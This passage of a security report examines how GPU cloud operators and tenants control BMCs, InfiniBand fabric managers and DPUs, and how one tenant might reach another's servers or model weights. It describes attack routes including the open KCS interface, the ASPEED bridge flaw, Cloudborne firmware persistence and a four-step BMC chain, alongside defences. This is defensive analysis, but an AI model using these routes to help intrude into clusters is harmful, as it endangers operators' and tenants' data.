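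| Bare-metal rental at a neocloud | The operator, with NVIDIA's software; some tenants also get access, according to Nanos and colleagues | InfiniBand: the operator, at CoreWeave. NVLink in a whole eight-GPU server: the tenant, in Cisco's guide | The operator, at CoreWeave | A text console and its own InfiniBand partitions, with NVIDIA's software |
| Lease of a whole cluster or building | Nothing public on who sets them; Nanos and colleagues report access for CoreWeave's largest customers | The operator, as NVIDIA's requirements imply | The operator, under NVIDIA's requirements | BMC and fabric logs, firmware versions and restarts, under NVIDIA's requirements |
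| Owned servers in another company's data center | The AI company, as in Lenovo's instructions | The AI company, for example with NVIDIA's Mission Control | The AI company, with files from NVIDIA | Everything the BMC offers, as in Cisco's guide; nothing public on what the building's staff can reach |

Individual contracts may differ from these answers. A large AI company can negotiate unpublished terms, and the hyperscalers also rent out bare-metal servers.

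### Server makers, support staff and subcontractors

Other companies may have some access, or may handle equipment and records from the cluster. Server makers, for example, help with faults. If the owner of a Cisco GPU server can't solve a problem, Cisco asks for a support bundle, a package of diagnostic files from the machine. The bundle doesn't give Cisco a login, but it may contain useful information about the server and its network.

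Operators may also rely on the maker to know which firmware their servers are running. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for recording how a server is set up, names the server maker or the integrator (the company that assembles a cluster from several makers' parts) as the source of evidence for the server's firmware versions. Supermicro sells both servers and management software to neoclouds, so a flaw or a dishonest employee at one supplier could affect both.

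CoreWeave handles repairs and returns faulty parts to vendors without involving its customers. If a drive fails before anyone can erase it, whoever receives it may also receive the tenant's data, unless the drive was encrypted.

Data center technicians can plug in devices, move cables and press buttons. A CoreWeave job advert describes support engineers who work with technicians on remote troubleshooting and hardware repairs, so one fault may involve several people in different places. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave employs all of its technicians directly and is one of the few neoclouds that hasn't used another company's GPUs to add capacity. When a neocloud does use another company's GPUs, the company that signs the tenant's contract may not hold the BMC passwords.

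A security supplier may also learn which servers in a cluster have unpatched flaws, even if it can't log in to them. CoreWeave uses Eclypsium, which found the AMI flaws, to scan its firmware for vulnerabilities.

Operators presumably ask NVIDIA's engineers for help with difficult faults, but there seems to be no public information on whether those engineers ever log in to an operator's BMCs or UFM servers.

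### Why operators keep control

Operators have good reason to keep control of these systems, because large clusters break down often. Nanos and colleagues cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which stopped 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or almost nine times a day. Only 47 of the stops were planned. An operator with central control can find a faulty server, take it out of service and add a replacement without asking each tenant for a password.

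Central control also makes patching faster. An operator can update thousands of identical BMCs with one system, while tenants who controlled their own BMCs might update them at different times or not at all. Tenants already cause some delay. As a tenant, NVIDIA expects providers to let it postpone ordinary maintenance for at least two weeks, although the providers can shorten this to minutes in an emergency.

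Denying tenants administrator access to the BMC also benefits the next tenant. Between rentals, the Infra Controller erases the server's drives, GPU memory and main memory. It also removes the server from the old tenant's InfiniBand partitions, and no one else can rent the server until that is done. If the previous tenant had been a BMC administrator, the operator would also have to check that they hadn't left altered firmware behind.

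Older cluster management tools needed a separate installation for each tenant. A neocloud that runs a single Infra Controller for dozens of tenants has fewer systems to patch and fewer passwords to protect, but a mistake or a break-in can affect every tenant at once.

A tenant can test its own host and read whatever logs the operator provides. It usually can't see who knows the site's BMC password, whether the operator has turned on the M_Key, or whether two people approved a risky change, so it has to trust the operator's staff and procedures. Even if the tenant gets BMC logs within two minutes, as NVIDIA requires, they come through the operator's systems. If one of the operator's administrators misused the BMC password, the login could look like routine maintenance.

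## Can one tenant reach another through these systems?

Researchers have shown parts of such an attack, but nobody seems to have publicly shown a complete one. A tenant with full control of a host can often command that server's BMC without a password. In one experiment, researchers altered the BMC firmware of a rented server, returned it, rented it again and found the change still there. Testers who rented small GPU clusters in 2025 and 2026 could see other customers' machines on the InfiniBand fabric. None of the testers reported using a BMC or a fabric manager to read another tenant's files or model weights.

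### From the host to its own BMC

The operator of a bare-metal server usually keeps the BMC's password, but that gives little protection if the host interface is open. A network caller logs in to an account to open a session, and the BMC checks each command against that account's privilege level. KCS, the traditional host interface, has no sessions, so the BMC has no account to check commands against.

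Moore found that OpenBMC treats every command that arrives over KCS as an administrator's. A program with full rights on the host can therefore create a BMC administrator account and choose its password. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts KCS to a list of approved commands, but someone has to turn it on. Lenovo's firmware lets an administrator set a lower privilege level for KCS.

HPE's servers have their own version of this channel. On iLO 4, AutoLogin gives software on the host full administrator rights over Redfish based on where the request came from, the same basis as AMI's "No Auth" setting. Moore's team also read the factory password of a physical iLO 4 from its host, which would give a tenant a working login if the operator had never changed the password.

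A tenant that wants to run its own code on the BMC can try to install altered firmware the same way. Eclypsium points out that the only remaining barrier is the signature check on updates, which some BMCs don't perform. A tenant in a virtual machine would first have to break out of it.

### The chips that exposed their memory

In January 2019, IBM engineers disclosed a way for the host to bypass the BMC's software. The flaw, CVE-2019-6260, is in how servers use two older ASPEED chips, the AST2400 and AST2500. These chips contain bridges, circuits that connect the host's internal channels directly to the BMC's memory.

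ASPEED included the bridges on purpose. According to *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), an account of the flaw, developers use them to rescue a BMC whose firmware no longer works. A host can also use them to run the chip's hardware when the BMC has no firmware of its own. Several of the bridges are on when the chip starts, and those the host can use require no password.

Software with full rights on the host could use the bridges to copy or replace the firmware of a running BMC. It could also change anything in the BMC's memory, including the stored hash of the main password, or stop the BMC's processor until someone cut the mains power. The engineers found the problem in OpenBMC, AMI and Supermicro firmware, and on servers with either Intel-compatible or IBM processors.

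They singled out rented bare-metal servers as exposed, because their tenant and operator are different organisations. IBM's bulletin, which AUSCERT's *ESB 2019.0834* (2019) reproduces, describes the flaw as breaking the principle that the BMC and the host are separate trust domains.

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, though people disagreed about whether to call the attack local or remote. The attack normally requires full rights on the host, which a bare-metal tenant has from the first day of the rental.

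Firmware can address the flaw by switching the bridges off, but on one of them the switch blocks only writing, so the host can still read the BMC's memory. Blocking reads too means disabling a wider function that the host needs for other tasks, such as setting up serial ports. OpenBMC therefore left each server platform's developers to decide whether to apply the fix. One kind of BMC restart also turns the bridges back on, and they stay on until the firmware switches them off again.

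Moore reports that affected chips continued to ship for years after 2019. Moore's list of these bridges still covers only the AST2400 and AST2500, so servers with the newer AST2600 are probably not exposed through them, though they can still have an open KCS channel.

### The next tenant and the neighbouring servers

Taking over the BMC gives a tenant little extra power over its own server, since the tenant already controls the host. A takeover endangers other tenants because the BMC stays in the server when the rental ends and is connected to the operator's management network.

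When a tenant leaves, the operator normally reinstalls the host's operating system but may not reinstall the BMC's firmware. If the departing tenant has altered that firmware, they may still control the server even after the reinstall. They could then wait for the next tenant to load something valuable.

The management network offers a way to attack servers that other tenants are using at the same time. Suppose tenant A wants the files on tenant B's server in the same cluster. The attack might go like this:

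1. A uses the host interface to take control of its own server's BMC.
2. From that BMC, A contacts B's BMC over the management network. A's host doesn't need a connection to that network.
3. A gets into B's BMC with a known password or a flaw that requires no login.
4. A restarts B's server from a disk image and copies any unencrypted drives.

Researchers have demonstrated versions of the first and third steps on different products, and the fourth uses ordinary BMC features. The second step depends on the operator's network. If BMCs can reach only the management software, as is reportedly the case at CoreWeave, A's attack fails at that step.

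NVIDIA's setup instructions for the Infra Controller seem to describe a single password shared by all the host BMCs at a site, which would make the third step much easier. BMCs that support IPMI store passwords in recoverable form, so a tenant who ran code on one could try to extract the shared password and log in to the rest.

### Cloudborne: renting the same server twice

Eclypsium tested the risk to a server's next tenant at SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM bought in 2013 and made part of its cloud business, and named the weakness Cloudborne. The researchers chose SoftLayer for its simple logistics and easy access to hardware, then noticed that it used Supermicro servers, which they knew from earlier research to be vulnerable. They also found a data center with only a few servers of one type, which made it easier to get the same machine back.

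The experiment went as follows:

1. They rented a server and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware on Supermicro's site. They recorded the server's serial numbers.
2. They changed a single bit in the firmware, inside a comment in a text file, so the change would be easy to recognise but do nothing.
3. They installed the altered firmware with an ordinary update tool and added a BMC account with administrator rights.
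4. They returned the server, and IBM prepared it for its next customer.
5. They kept requesting servers until one arrived with the same serial numbers.

The table compares what they found with the procedure that IBM (2019) announced afterwards.

| Item on the BMC | When Eclypsium got the server back | IBM's procedure from February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Added administrator account | Gone | Not mentioned |
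| Altered firmware | Still there | Reinstall factory firmware, even if the version looks current |
| Logs from the earlier rental | Still there | Erase |
| Main BMC password | Unchanged | Generate a new one |

IBM was evidently cleaning up accounts but not firmware. A new customer could have used the surviving logs to see what the previous one had done, and the unchanged password could have helped a former customer get back in.

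The harmless change showed that firmware altered by one customer could reach the next. It also showed that the BMC accepted an image that no longer matched the manufacturer's, so any signature check it had didn't work. Eclypsium didn't install a working implant or touch another customer's data.

### "Low" or 9.3

IBM's security team rated the flaw low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium, however, scored it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical.

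IBM said that a BMC has too little processing power and memory for such attacks to be easy, that it had found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw, and that each client's BMCs had their own private network. A spokesperson told ITPro Today (*Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn't Limited to IBM*) that the likely effect on clients was low because of the fix and the difficulty of the attack.

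The private networks protect neighbouring servers well, but they don't protect a server's next tenant, which was the risk Eclypsium had tested. The argument about processing power is weaker. A BMC doesn't need much processing power to restart a host from another disk, and an iLO 4 had enough for Synacktiv's attack on a running server. However, an attacker at SoftLayer couldn't easily choose who got the server next, so the attack is a poor way to reach a particular company.

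IBM was slow to respond. Eclypsium first reported the flaw on 6 September 2018 and followed up several times. On 16 February 2019, it still hadn't seen the fixes in place. IBM published its statement on 25 February, the day before Eclypsium's report came out.

Reinstalling firmware that already reports the latest version is sensible, because altered firmware can report a false version. But IBM doesn't explain in its statement how it reinstalls the firmware or checks the result, so it's unclear whether its procedure would remove malware that fakes updates, as iLOBleed did.

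Neither Eclypsium nor The Register tested other providers. Eclypsium said those providers had the same problem, while The Register, in *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware*, suspected that the big ones already reinstalled firmware between customers.

### What has changed since 2019

Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable KCS, and NVIDIA requires its own suppliers to return firmware to a known good state between tenants. But some GPU clouds still seem to make IBM's mistake. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, list common design errors at GPU clouds, including passing machines from one tenant to the next without automatically reinstalling everything, firmware included, and giving tenants access to the BMC network.

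GPU servers often also have a DPU, a separate computer that can carry changes from one tenant to the next. NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs default to a "host-trusted" mode, in which the host can install a new operating system on the card through RShim, a private link to the DPU's processor. A bare-metal tenant controls the host, so they may be able to replace the software meant to contain them. Reinstalling the host afterwards doesn't affect the DPU.

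Nanos and colleagues looked for this link at a handful of providers and found it on at least one host. They don't describe using it to log in to the DPU or change anything there.

### What testers could see from rented clusters

SemiAnalysis bases its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds partly on tests of clusters that the providers supply. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rates 84 providers. Many supplied a supposedly isolated cluster of two or four servers, on which the testers expected to see 16 or 32 InfiniBand endpoints (eight per server). They saw far more because the providers had set the P_Keys wrongly or not at all. The article doesn't give the number of providers with this fault.

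In April 2026, Nanos, Shan and Cheang reported in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that they had been able to see every other endpoint on the network of FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese provider, in November 2025. They found the same fault at Ori, which has data centers in London and Dallas. SemiAnalysis also noted that Lambda, a larger provider, was still working to add InfiniBand keys that separate tenants.

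The August 2026 article is based on a new round of tests from April to July, with extensive testing of 32 clusters from 25 providers. The testers used published descriptions of known flaws to look for outdated software and wrong settings. The table lists the findings most relevant to separation between tenants.

| System | What the testers found | How far they went |
|---|---|---|
| BMC networks | Some were open to tenants and revealed information about other tenants | No BMC login reported |
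| InfiniBand, first provider | 532 hostnames, some of them other customers' | Stopped at the list |
| InfiniBand, second provider | 80 nodes, seen from a rental of four servers | Listed the nodes |
| Monitoring dashboard | An access key that worked for every tenant's logs and measurements | Used it to see what was available |
| Kubernetes | Several tenants sharing one badly outdated cluster | Ran code across the boundary between two tenants, both their own |

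At the first InfiniBand provider, the testers had their own partition, but the operator had left the default partition's full-member P_Key active. The SA_Key was also wrong, and a standard query to the subnet manager's directory returned the 532 names. The article doesn't name the provider, but the test may date from 2025 because the fault matches the one at FPT and Ori.

The second provider hadn't set an M_Key. It had also made the testers' four servers full members of the default partition, which held every node on the fabric. The servers could list 80 nodes but, oddly, couldn't exchange test messages with each other. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before the cluster was ready for production, so its paying customers may have had better protection, although the article doesn't establish that.

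### From a list of names to another tenant's data

The hostnames alone can help an attacker by revealing who the other customers are and which machines are theirs, but they don't give access to those machines.

Full membership of the default partition is more serious, because it probably meant the P_Keys did not protect the second provider's tenants from each other. An attacker would still have needed a connection, an R_Key and an address to read another server's memory.

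The missing M_Key might even have let a tenant change partitions or routes without logging in to the fabric manager. Nanos and colleagues warn in their 2025 article that a tenant on a poorly secured fabric could attempt this. The testers don't report trying it, so it's unclear whether some other protection would have stopped them.

There is less evidence on BMC networks. The August article mentions them in one line of a list, without giving the number of providers or describing what the testers saw. A tenant who can reach another tenant's BMC still needs a password or a suitable flaw to get in, though neither is rare.

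The testers got furthest through other systems. In the Kubernetes case, the provider ran several tenants on shared servers with software more than two years out of date. The testers developed their attack in an afternoon. vCluster, whose software the provider used, replied that it tells providers in its documentation to give each tenant separate servers when they need strong isolation. The August article also reports reading other tenants' data through misconfigured Kubernetes services.

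The dashboard exposed measurements such as GPU use and NVLink traffic from banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. These measurements could help an attacker choose a target, but the article doesn't list model weights among the exposed data.

These results suggest that someone may be able to reach another tenant at a careless provider without a BMC or a fabric manager. Most of the results come from small clusters, however. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator read-only access to the labs' own systems. The testers' position was closer to that of a startup with four servers on a shared fabric.

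### How the providers responded

SemiAnalysis reported its findings to every provider it tested and gave each 90 days to act. It says all of them either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a second check within that time. Some were slow or hostile at first, and SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors.

In April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about the visible endpoints. The team argued that the sentence could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test. If SemiAnalysis has described the exchange accurately, the provider didn't dispute that its keys had been wrong.

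SemiAnalysis has commercial reasons to draw attention to its ratings. It sells subscriptions, GPU price data and financial models of the same industry, and its articles promote them. In the first ClusterMAX report, Patel and colleagues stated that no client payments were related to the ratings. Readers cannot independently check this statement or most of the test results.

How providers supply the clusters could also skew the results in either direction. Providers know a reviewer is coming, and in 2025 some fixed serious flaws only after SemiAnalysis contacted them. Others set up unfamiliar software in a hurry, which may have caused mistakes that ordinary customers wouldn't encounter.

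The August article doesn't name the providers involved in its most serious findings. This protects their customers from some risk, but a company renting GPUs can't tell from the article whether its provider was one of them.

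## Which defences work, and what do they leave open?

An operator can close most of the known routes by which one tenant could reach another with ordinary precautions, such as isolated management networks, unique passwords and a full set of InfiniBand keys. These precautions do little against the operator's own administrators, or against an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems. Confidential computing is the main technical defence against both, but it also has gaps.

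In June 2023, NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA jointly published the main US guidance on hardening BMCs. According to the extracts in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, tools such as anti-malware software and intrusion detection are ineffective against a BMC that an attacker already controls. Preventing the initial compromise therefore matters a great deal.

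### Keeping BMCs away from tenants and from each other

A separate management network blocks the most direct routes to a BMC, which are from the internet and from a tenant's own network. The NSA and CISA recommend giving BMCs their own virtual network and limiting which machines can contact them. That alone may leave BMCs able to contact each other, since they share the network. To stop a tenant from attacking a neighbour through its own server's BMC, the operator needs switch rules that let each BMC communicate only with the management software, as CoreWeave reportedly has.

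A cluster could satisfy the US government's rule on exposed interfaces and still let tenants reach its management interfaces. CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a directive from June 2023, gives federal civilian agencies 14 days to protect a management interface that CISA finds on the internet, including BMCs such as iLO and iDRAC. The directive usually covers infrastructure that agencies rent in the cloud. FedRAMP (2023), which approves cloud services for federal use, published guidance on it. But an agency can comply by making the interface reachable only from inside its own network. In a rented cluster, a similar rule would block access from the internet but not from a tenant who is already inside the network.

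The stricter designs that CISA accepts put a jumpbox or an access checkpoint in front of the interface. CISA wants the checkpoint to be separate from the device it protects, so that a flaw in the device's login isn't enough to let an attacker in. To exploit AMI's 2025 login bypass, for example, an attacker would have had to get past the checkpoint before sending the forged header.

The main burden is keeping these rules correct as servers are added and removed. An attacker who takes over the jumpbox or the management software can still reach every BMC behind it.

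### Closing the host interface

Network rules don't affect the host interface, through which a bare-metal tenant can command its own server's BMC. The operator has to turn off every such channel separately, including KCS and any network over internal USB. Administrators can then no longer repair the BMC's settings or update its firmware from the host's operating system.

Closing the host's channel to the BMC is one of the few defences that a tenant can check without the operator's help, by seeing whether the BMC responds to an ordinary status query from the host. However, a factory reset or a firmware update might turn the channel back on. Closing it also doesn't disable the hardware bridges in older ASPEED chips, or protect the host from someone who controls the BMC, who can still restart the host or change what it boots.

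On servers with a BlueField DPU, the operator also has to switch the card from host-trusted to zero-trust mode so that the tenant can't replace the card's software.

### Unique passwords and prompt patches

Unique random passwords protect against attackers who guess passwords or try factory defaults. They also limit the damage from a break-in, because a password stolen from one BMC doesn't work on another. The NSA and CISA advise operators to change default passwords as soon as possible and to give each administrator a separate account, if the BMC supports it. But most BMCs don't connect to the systems that companies use to manage staff accounts. A large operator therefore needs software to set and store thousands of passwords, and an attacker who breaks into that software's password store gets all of them.

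Even the best password doesn't protect against a flaw that skips the login, so the operator needs a patch. The official advice to check for BMC updates monthly or quarterly seems too slow for the worst flaws. Eclypsium's March 2025 disclosure of the AMI bypass included working demonstration code, so an operator on a quarterly schedule could have stayed exposed for up to three months.

The NSA and CISA also suggest combining BMC updates with routine maintenance. This reduces downtime and is reasonable for minor flaws, but an operator should patch a login bypass at once or isolate the BMCs until it can.

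Patches can't protect against flaws that only attackers know about. RAND, a US research organisation, found in 2017 that a median of five years passes between an exploit developer discovering such a flaw and an outsider discovering it too, though that figure isn't specific to BMCs.

### Reinstalling firmware and proving it

Reinstalling the BMC's firmware between tenants blocks the Cloudborne attack that Eclypsium demonstrated. The server can't be rented out during the reinstall, and a failed update could leave it unusable. But the BMC often installs its own firmware, and altered firmware can fake an update, as iLOBleed did. Writing the flash through a separate chip that the BMC doesn't control is safer.

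The NSA and CISA also recommend regularly copying BMC firmware and inspecting it for changes, which some security tools can now do. This has a similar weakness, because if the BMC supplies the copy, altered firmware could presumably supply a clean one.

Attestation gives stronger evidence. A separate security chip, often a trusted platform module (TPM), stores hashes of the software that a component loaded when it started, and signs a report of them with its own key. A valid report on the BMC would prove to a tenant that this machine's BMC started with a particular firmware version. It wouldn't prove that the version has no flaws, that nobody has broken into the BMC since it started, or that only the right people have its password.

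Many tenants may not be able to get such a report. The NSA and CISA warn that a server with a TPM doesn't necessarily collect data about its BMC, and that older servers may have no way to monitor the BMC's integrity. They recommend moving sensitive work to hardware that checks both BMC and host firmware.

Someone inside the data center can also attack the TPM's wiring by placing a device called an interposer between the TPM and the chip whose software hashes it records. Without a defence, the interposer could presumably replace the real hashes with false ones. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes a defence against this attack.

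### Setting every InfiniBand key

NVIDIA notes that P_Keys don't apply to subnet management packets, so an operator that separates tenants with P_Keys also needs the management keys. Without the M_Key, a tenant that can't send data to other tenants may still be able to send commands to the switches.

The keys add little overhead but are easy to misconfigure. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, written for operators of its Infra Controller, lists more than a dozen values to set by hand, including limited membership of the default partition, a separate M_Key for each port, and M_Key protection level 2. The AM_Key isn't among them, so operators who use in-network aggregation would presumably have to set that as well.

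The keys are also only as safe as the UFM server that holds them. According to the same runbook, UFM comes with a simple, publicly documented administrator password, and its replacement can be as short as four characters. Other software can log in with an access token instead, and the token in NVIDIA's example is valid for ten years. An intruder who copied such a token could use it until someone revoked it. NVIDIA also supports certificates that let UFM and the Infra Controller verify each other.

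### Oracle's controls for tenants with full rights

Oracle went further when it began renting out bare-metal GB200 servers on InfiniBand. It assumed that tenants would have full rights on their hosts and would try to misuse their network adapters.

| What a tenant might try | Oracle's control | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Install adapter firmware that ignores partitions | The adapter accepts only signed firmware, and the switch also checks P_Keys | A sound signature check and correct switch settings |
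| Copy another server's GUID | The subnet manager has a map of every link | An inventory that keeps up with repairs |
| Pose as the subnet manager | Each device has its own M_Key, and the adapter blocks management packets from the host | Adapter firmware, and the secrecy of the keys |
| Look up other tenants' machines | Sensitive requests need the SA_Key | A correct list of sensitive requests |
| Flood the subnet manager with requests | Limits on the rate of requests | Limits that don't also block normal work |

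The operator uses GUIDs to assign servers to partitions, but Oracle found that a tenant with full rights can change its adapter's GUID. If tenant A copies the GUID of tenant B's server, at best the subnet manager detects the duplicate and cuts off both servers. If B's server is switched off at the time, there may be no duplicate to detect, and A might receive B's P_Key.

Oracle solved this with a map of the fabric. Its rack manufacturing teams record the GUID of every switch and adapter during factory tests. Oracle's software combines these records with the planned cabling and gives the subnet manager the expected GUID for each port. If a port has the wrong GUID, the subnet manager disables only that port. Oracle automated the map because it has to change whenever someone replaces a part.

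According to Oracle, most operators use one management key for the whole fabric. Oracle gives each device its own key and changes the keys daily, so a stolen key should work on only one device for about a day.

Blocking management packets at the adapter also protects the fabric when the real subnet manager stops responding and M_Key protection lapses. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before the tenant gets the server.

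Several of these controls run in the adapter, which sits inside the tenant's own server. A flaw in the adapter's firmware, such as those NVIDIA disclosed in its network cards in 2025, could weaken more than one control at once. The switch's checks would still apply, because the tenant doesn't control the switch. Oracle's design looks strong, but the only public account of it is Oracle's own, and no outside tests seem to have been published.

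### NVIDIA's one-click profiles

Oracle had to join the InfiniBand trade association to get the specifications, and worked with its hardware vendor on undocumented details. Few neoclouds are likely to do the same. The UFM security profiles NVIDIA introduced in June 2026 should help, because they apply many of these settings at once. NVIDIA says this cuts the work from hours or days to minutes.

The General profile is for single-tenant clusters, while Bare Metal Cloud and the stricter Secured Bare Metal Cloud are for shared ones. Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds a list of permitted GUIDs to the management keys and traffic limits. NVIDIA adds each new security feature to the relevant profile, so operators don't have to discover it themselves.

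Even the strictest profile may not match Oracle's design. NVIDIA's best practices for InfiniBand include adapters that block management packets and a fixed map of the fabric, but its description of the profile mentions neither. A list of permitted GUIDs might not catch a tenant that copied one of them.

NVIDIA says in the same announcement that P_Keys separate tenants "cryptographically and logically". This is misleading because the keys don't encrypt anything under any of the profiles. A tenant that wants encryption has to add it in its own software.

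An administrator can also check UFM's security settings by running a report that, according to NVIDIA, looks for errors in UFM's configuration files and partitions. The report could have caught the missing keys that SemiAnalysis found at some providers. It can't show whether an attacker could get past a correct configuration, and an intruder who controls UFM could presumably falsify the result.

The profiles cover only InfiniBand. An operator still has to separate tenants on Ethernet and NVLink, and NVIDIA offers the Infra Controller for this.

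### Confidential computing against a hostile BMC

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever runs the machine. On NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which predates the Blackwell generation, it depends on features of AMD and Intel processors. The tenant's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the rest of the host can't use. The GPU then sets up its own protected memory and exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine.

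Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined NVIDIA's protection system on an H100 server in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The system is supposed to hold even if an attacker controls the host's operating system and firmware, uses the BMC to change the GPU's configuration, or replaces the GPU's firmware.

Suppose an intruder controls the BMC of such a server while a tenant runs a model in a confidential virtual machine. If the BMC reads host memory through DMA, it should get only encrypted data. If the intruder restarts the server, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see it. If they install altered GPU firmware, the GPU should reject it because it lacks NVIDIA's signature. The intruder can still switch the server off, since the guarantee doesn't cover availability.

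Before sending the weights, the tenant's software can request a signed attestation report from the GPU. The signature traces back to a secret that NVIDIA builds into each chip. The report contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the software compares with reference values from NVIDIA. A tenant that releases the decryption key for its weights only after the measurements match is much better protected than one that stores the key on the server.

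Some GPUs protect more of the weights' path than others. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes two large gaps in the H100 that the Blackwell generation closes.

| Where the weights are | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host, but not encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
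| Drives and ordinary networks | Only if the tenant's software encrypts them | Only if the tenant's software encrypts them |

H100 GPUs can share data securely only through the host, which is much slower than NVLink. Encrypting transfers between the processor and GPU and starting each program on the GPU also take time. The slowdown should therefore be smaller for work that keeps the weights in GPU memory than for work that moves data back and forth.

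### What researchers found in it

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks between the virtual machine and the GPU. In one channel, the system encrypted the content of commands but left most of their metadata readable. An attacker on the host could see which operations were running, and could possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands. In another channel, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size.

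None of these leaks exposes model weights. But the researchers couldn't assess the path through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running code on GPUs, because parts of it are closed source. Most weights probably reach the GPU by that path.

The researchers also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, so almost everything was hidden from the host. But 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do. All of this work was done on a single H100 with older drivers. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, which may have fixed some of the problems since.

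The larger weakness is probably the processor, because an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also gets the data on its GPU. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's protections, half of them from 2025 or 2026. Processor makers can fix many such flaws with firmware updates, but the operator has to install them. A tenant can at least refuse to send its weights to a server whose attestation report shows old firmware.

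Bare-metal tenants would also have to run their own hypervisor to use confidential computing on the H100. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the GPU needs a hypervisor that supports confidential computing, as well as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. GB200 and GB300 racks use NVIDIA's own Grace processors, which have neither feature, so a tenant would need to ask what protection is available there.

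The defences only partly protect the fabric. NVLink encryption limits what a hostile fabric manager could read, but the manager could still disconnect the GPUs, and Yin and Wang's tests suggest that a tenant can't verify it.

### What the highest security levels ask for

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels for AI companies. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker personally estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3.

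The top level would require completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts weights only internally and never releases them in decrypted form. SecurityWeek reported that such measures could take five years to put in place. If the hardware worked as intended, a BMC could restart the server or disrupt the job but couldn't read the model.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned level 5 into draft requirements, with advice from security staff at AI labs, cloud companies and government. The draft requires GPUs and similar chips to protect weights even when an attacker controls the host, to encrypt links such as NVLink, and to run only signed code. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell doesn't meet this standard because its memory isolation still depends on the processor and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

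They also warn that an attacker might extract the model weights by combining several operations that the system allows individually. Neither encryption nor current chips can prevent this.

For that reason, the draft also limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The limit is in hardware, so it should hold even if every other defence fails. The draft doesn't specify a rate, but at 100 kilobytes per second, copying a terabyte would take almost four months. The limit would have to cover the management network too, because a BMC with its own port can send data without using the host's network cards.

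This defence suits a lab that uses its models internally, because their useful output is much smaller than the weights. It is harder to combine with training across several sites, which may need to exchange large amounts of data. The draft would have companies move this data between sites on encrypted physical media.

### What a tenant can put in the contract

Patel and colleagues recommend that tenants write network isolation into their main agreement with the provider. For InfiniBand, the agreement would list each key that the provider must set: the P_Key, M_Key, SM_Key, CC_Key and AM_Key, plus the VS_Key, which protects NVIDIA's diagnostic tools. This is useful partly because a provider unfamiliar with these keys will have to learn about them before signing.

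Those clauses cover only the networks. The flaws in BMCs suggest several more clauses, some of which a tenant can check much more easily than others.

| Possible clause | How the tenant could check it |
|---|---|
| The provider isolates the tenant on InfiniBand and sets every key | Count the endpoints visible from its own servers, and ask for UFM's security report |
| The provider closes the host interface | Send the BMC a harmless query from the host |
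| BMCs can't contact each other | Ask for an outside test |
| The provider reinstalls BMC firmware before handover | Ask for attestation, if the servers support it |
| The provider fixes serious BMC and UFM flaws by a set deadline | Compare reported firmware versions with the vendors' notices |
| Two people approve each use of a BMC's console or boot settings | Review the logs, which come from the provider |
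| The same rules bind subcontractors | Ask who owns and runs each server |

NVIDIA's requirements for its own suppliers already include several of these, so a smaller tenant could use those requirements as a model. Thiergart and colleagues also require companies to pass security terms down to subcontractors, which matters when a neocloud rents its GPUs from someone else.

A company that buys its own servers can ask its vendors for better security. NVIDIA advises customers to find out how their vendors build and test BMC firmware, and to insist on basic memory protections like those missing from AMI's firmware. Security features in GPUs take longer, because the maker has to design them into the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to specify these features years in advance, then test a sample of the chips before accepting delivery.

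A contract gives the provider a reason to be careful and the tenant a claim for damages. It can't undo the theft of a model, and the tenant may never learn that the provider broke the terms.

### When the operator is compromised or coerced

Most of these defences rely on the operator to set them up and leave them on. An administrator with the right passwords can reopen a host interface, add a server to another tenant's partition or boot a host from a different disk. No setting on the BMC or the fabric manager can prevent this, because changing those settings is part of the administrator's job.

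According to RAND, an attacker can get an administrator to cooperate by bribing them, threatening them or their family, or training a suitable candidate before they apply for the job. The attacker doesn't have to reveal who they are, so someone who would never help a foreign government might help a person who claims to want more openness about AI. Requiring two people for risky actions makes these methods harder, since the attacker has to win over or deceive both.

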